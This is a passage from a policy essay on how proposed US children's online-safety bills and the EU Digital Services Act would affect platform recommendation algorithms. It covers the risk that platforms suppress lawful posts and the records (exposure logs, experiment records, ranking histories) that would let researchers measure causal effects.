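There is evidence that services respond in this way. In 2018 Congress removed some Section 230 protection for content that promotes prostitution or sex trafficking, and Craigslist closed its entire personals section within days. YouTube's restrictions on children's videos similarly reduced the supply of presumably lawful videos. But neither case involved a duty of care over ranking. Craigslist faced liability for hosting advertisements, whereas a platform worried about liability for its recommendations can stop recommending a post and leave it up.

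A stronger reply from supporters of the bills is that a duty of reasonable care isn't liability for every injury. If using the software counts as reasonable care, the service in the example owes nothing for the 10 dangerous posts it misses and has a reason to keep recommending the other 855. KOSA as introduced also let minors search for whatever they wanted, and both Senate bills forbid officials from enforcing the duty on the basis of viewpoint.

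These limits weaken the incentive but don't remove it. A platform can't be sure what a jury will consider reasonable, and defending a case costs money even if the platform wins. The text of the Algorithm Accountability Act also applies its ban on viewpoint enforcement to a government commission but not to private lawsuits. Platforms therefore seem likely to suppress some lawful posts, but how many is unknown. Suppression can also prevent harm, as it seems to have done under Germany's NetzDG law. A fair assessment would count both the injuries a law prevents and the lawful posts people no longer see.

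### Records that would let outsiders check

Platforms already hold much of the evidence that would settle these disputes. Three kinds of record would be particularly useful.

| Record | What it should contain | What outsiders could check |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure logs | Each post shown, its position, the time, and whether a follow, a search or a recommendation supplied it | How much exposure changed, and for whom |
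| Experiment records | Every relevant trial, including unpublished ones, with its groups, dates and outcomes | What happened when a feature was absent |
| Ranking history | The date, scope and purpose of each change, with the old and new weights | Whether a break in behaviour coincided with a change |

Outsiders could reproduce the 64% figure from exposure logs alone, but could not tell whether it reflects a causal effect. To find out, they would need the records of any experiments in which Facebook hid its group recommendations. They would need all of these records, because otherwise the company could release only the reassuring ones. With a history of ranking changes, researchers would also no longer have to match breaks in their data to hundreds of public announcements.

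The Digital Services Act goes furthest towards providing this access. Since October 2025, researchers vetted by national regulators have been able to request non-public data from very large platforms to study systemic risks. The law also gives qualifying researchers access to public data, but the European Commission preliminarily found in October 2025 that Meta and TikTok had made this access too burdensome. In December it fined X €120 million, partly for obstructing researchers' access to public data. Britain gave ministers the power in 2025 to create a similar system.

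The House's KIDS Act would require annual independent audits. According to the Congressional Research Service, the audits would cover matters such as whether minors are likely to use the platform, what safeguards it offers and how it handles reports. An auditor could describe all of these accurately without learning how the algorithm affected anyone.

The American bills could still produce causal evidence, because they would let minors turn off personalised recommendations. A regulator could have platforms show a prominent reminder of this option to a randomly chosen half of minors before showing it to the rest. The reminder would then serve as an instrument, like Australia's age limit, for estimating the effect of turning off recommendations on minors who did so because of the reminder. Comparing all minors who turn them off with those who don't would be misleading, because they choose for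 themselves.

Exposure logs can reveal someone's health, sexuality or politics, so publishing them would be dangerous. Researchers could instead analyze them on a secure system and take away only totals for large groups. Experiment results and the dates of ranking changes contain far less personal information, and companies would probably object to releasing them mainly on grounds of commercial secrecy. A regulator could partly address that objection by delaying publication, but companies would have to preserve the records from the start.
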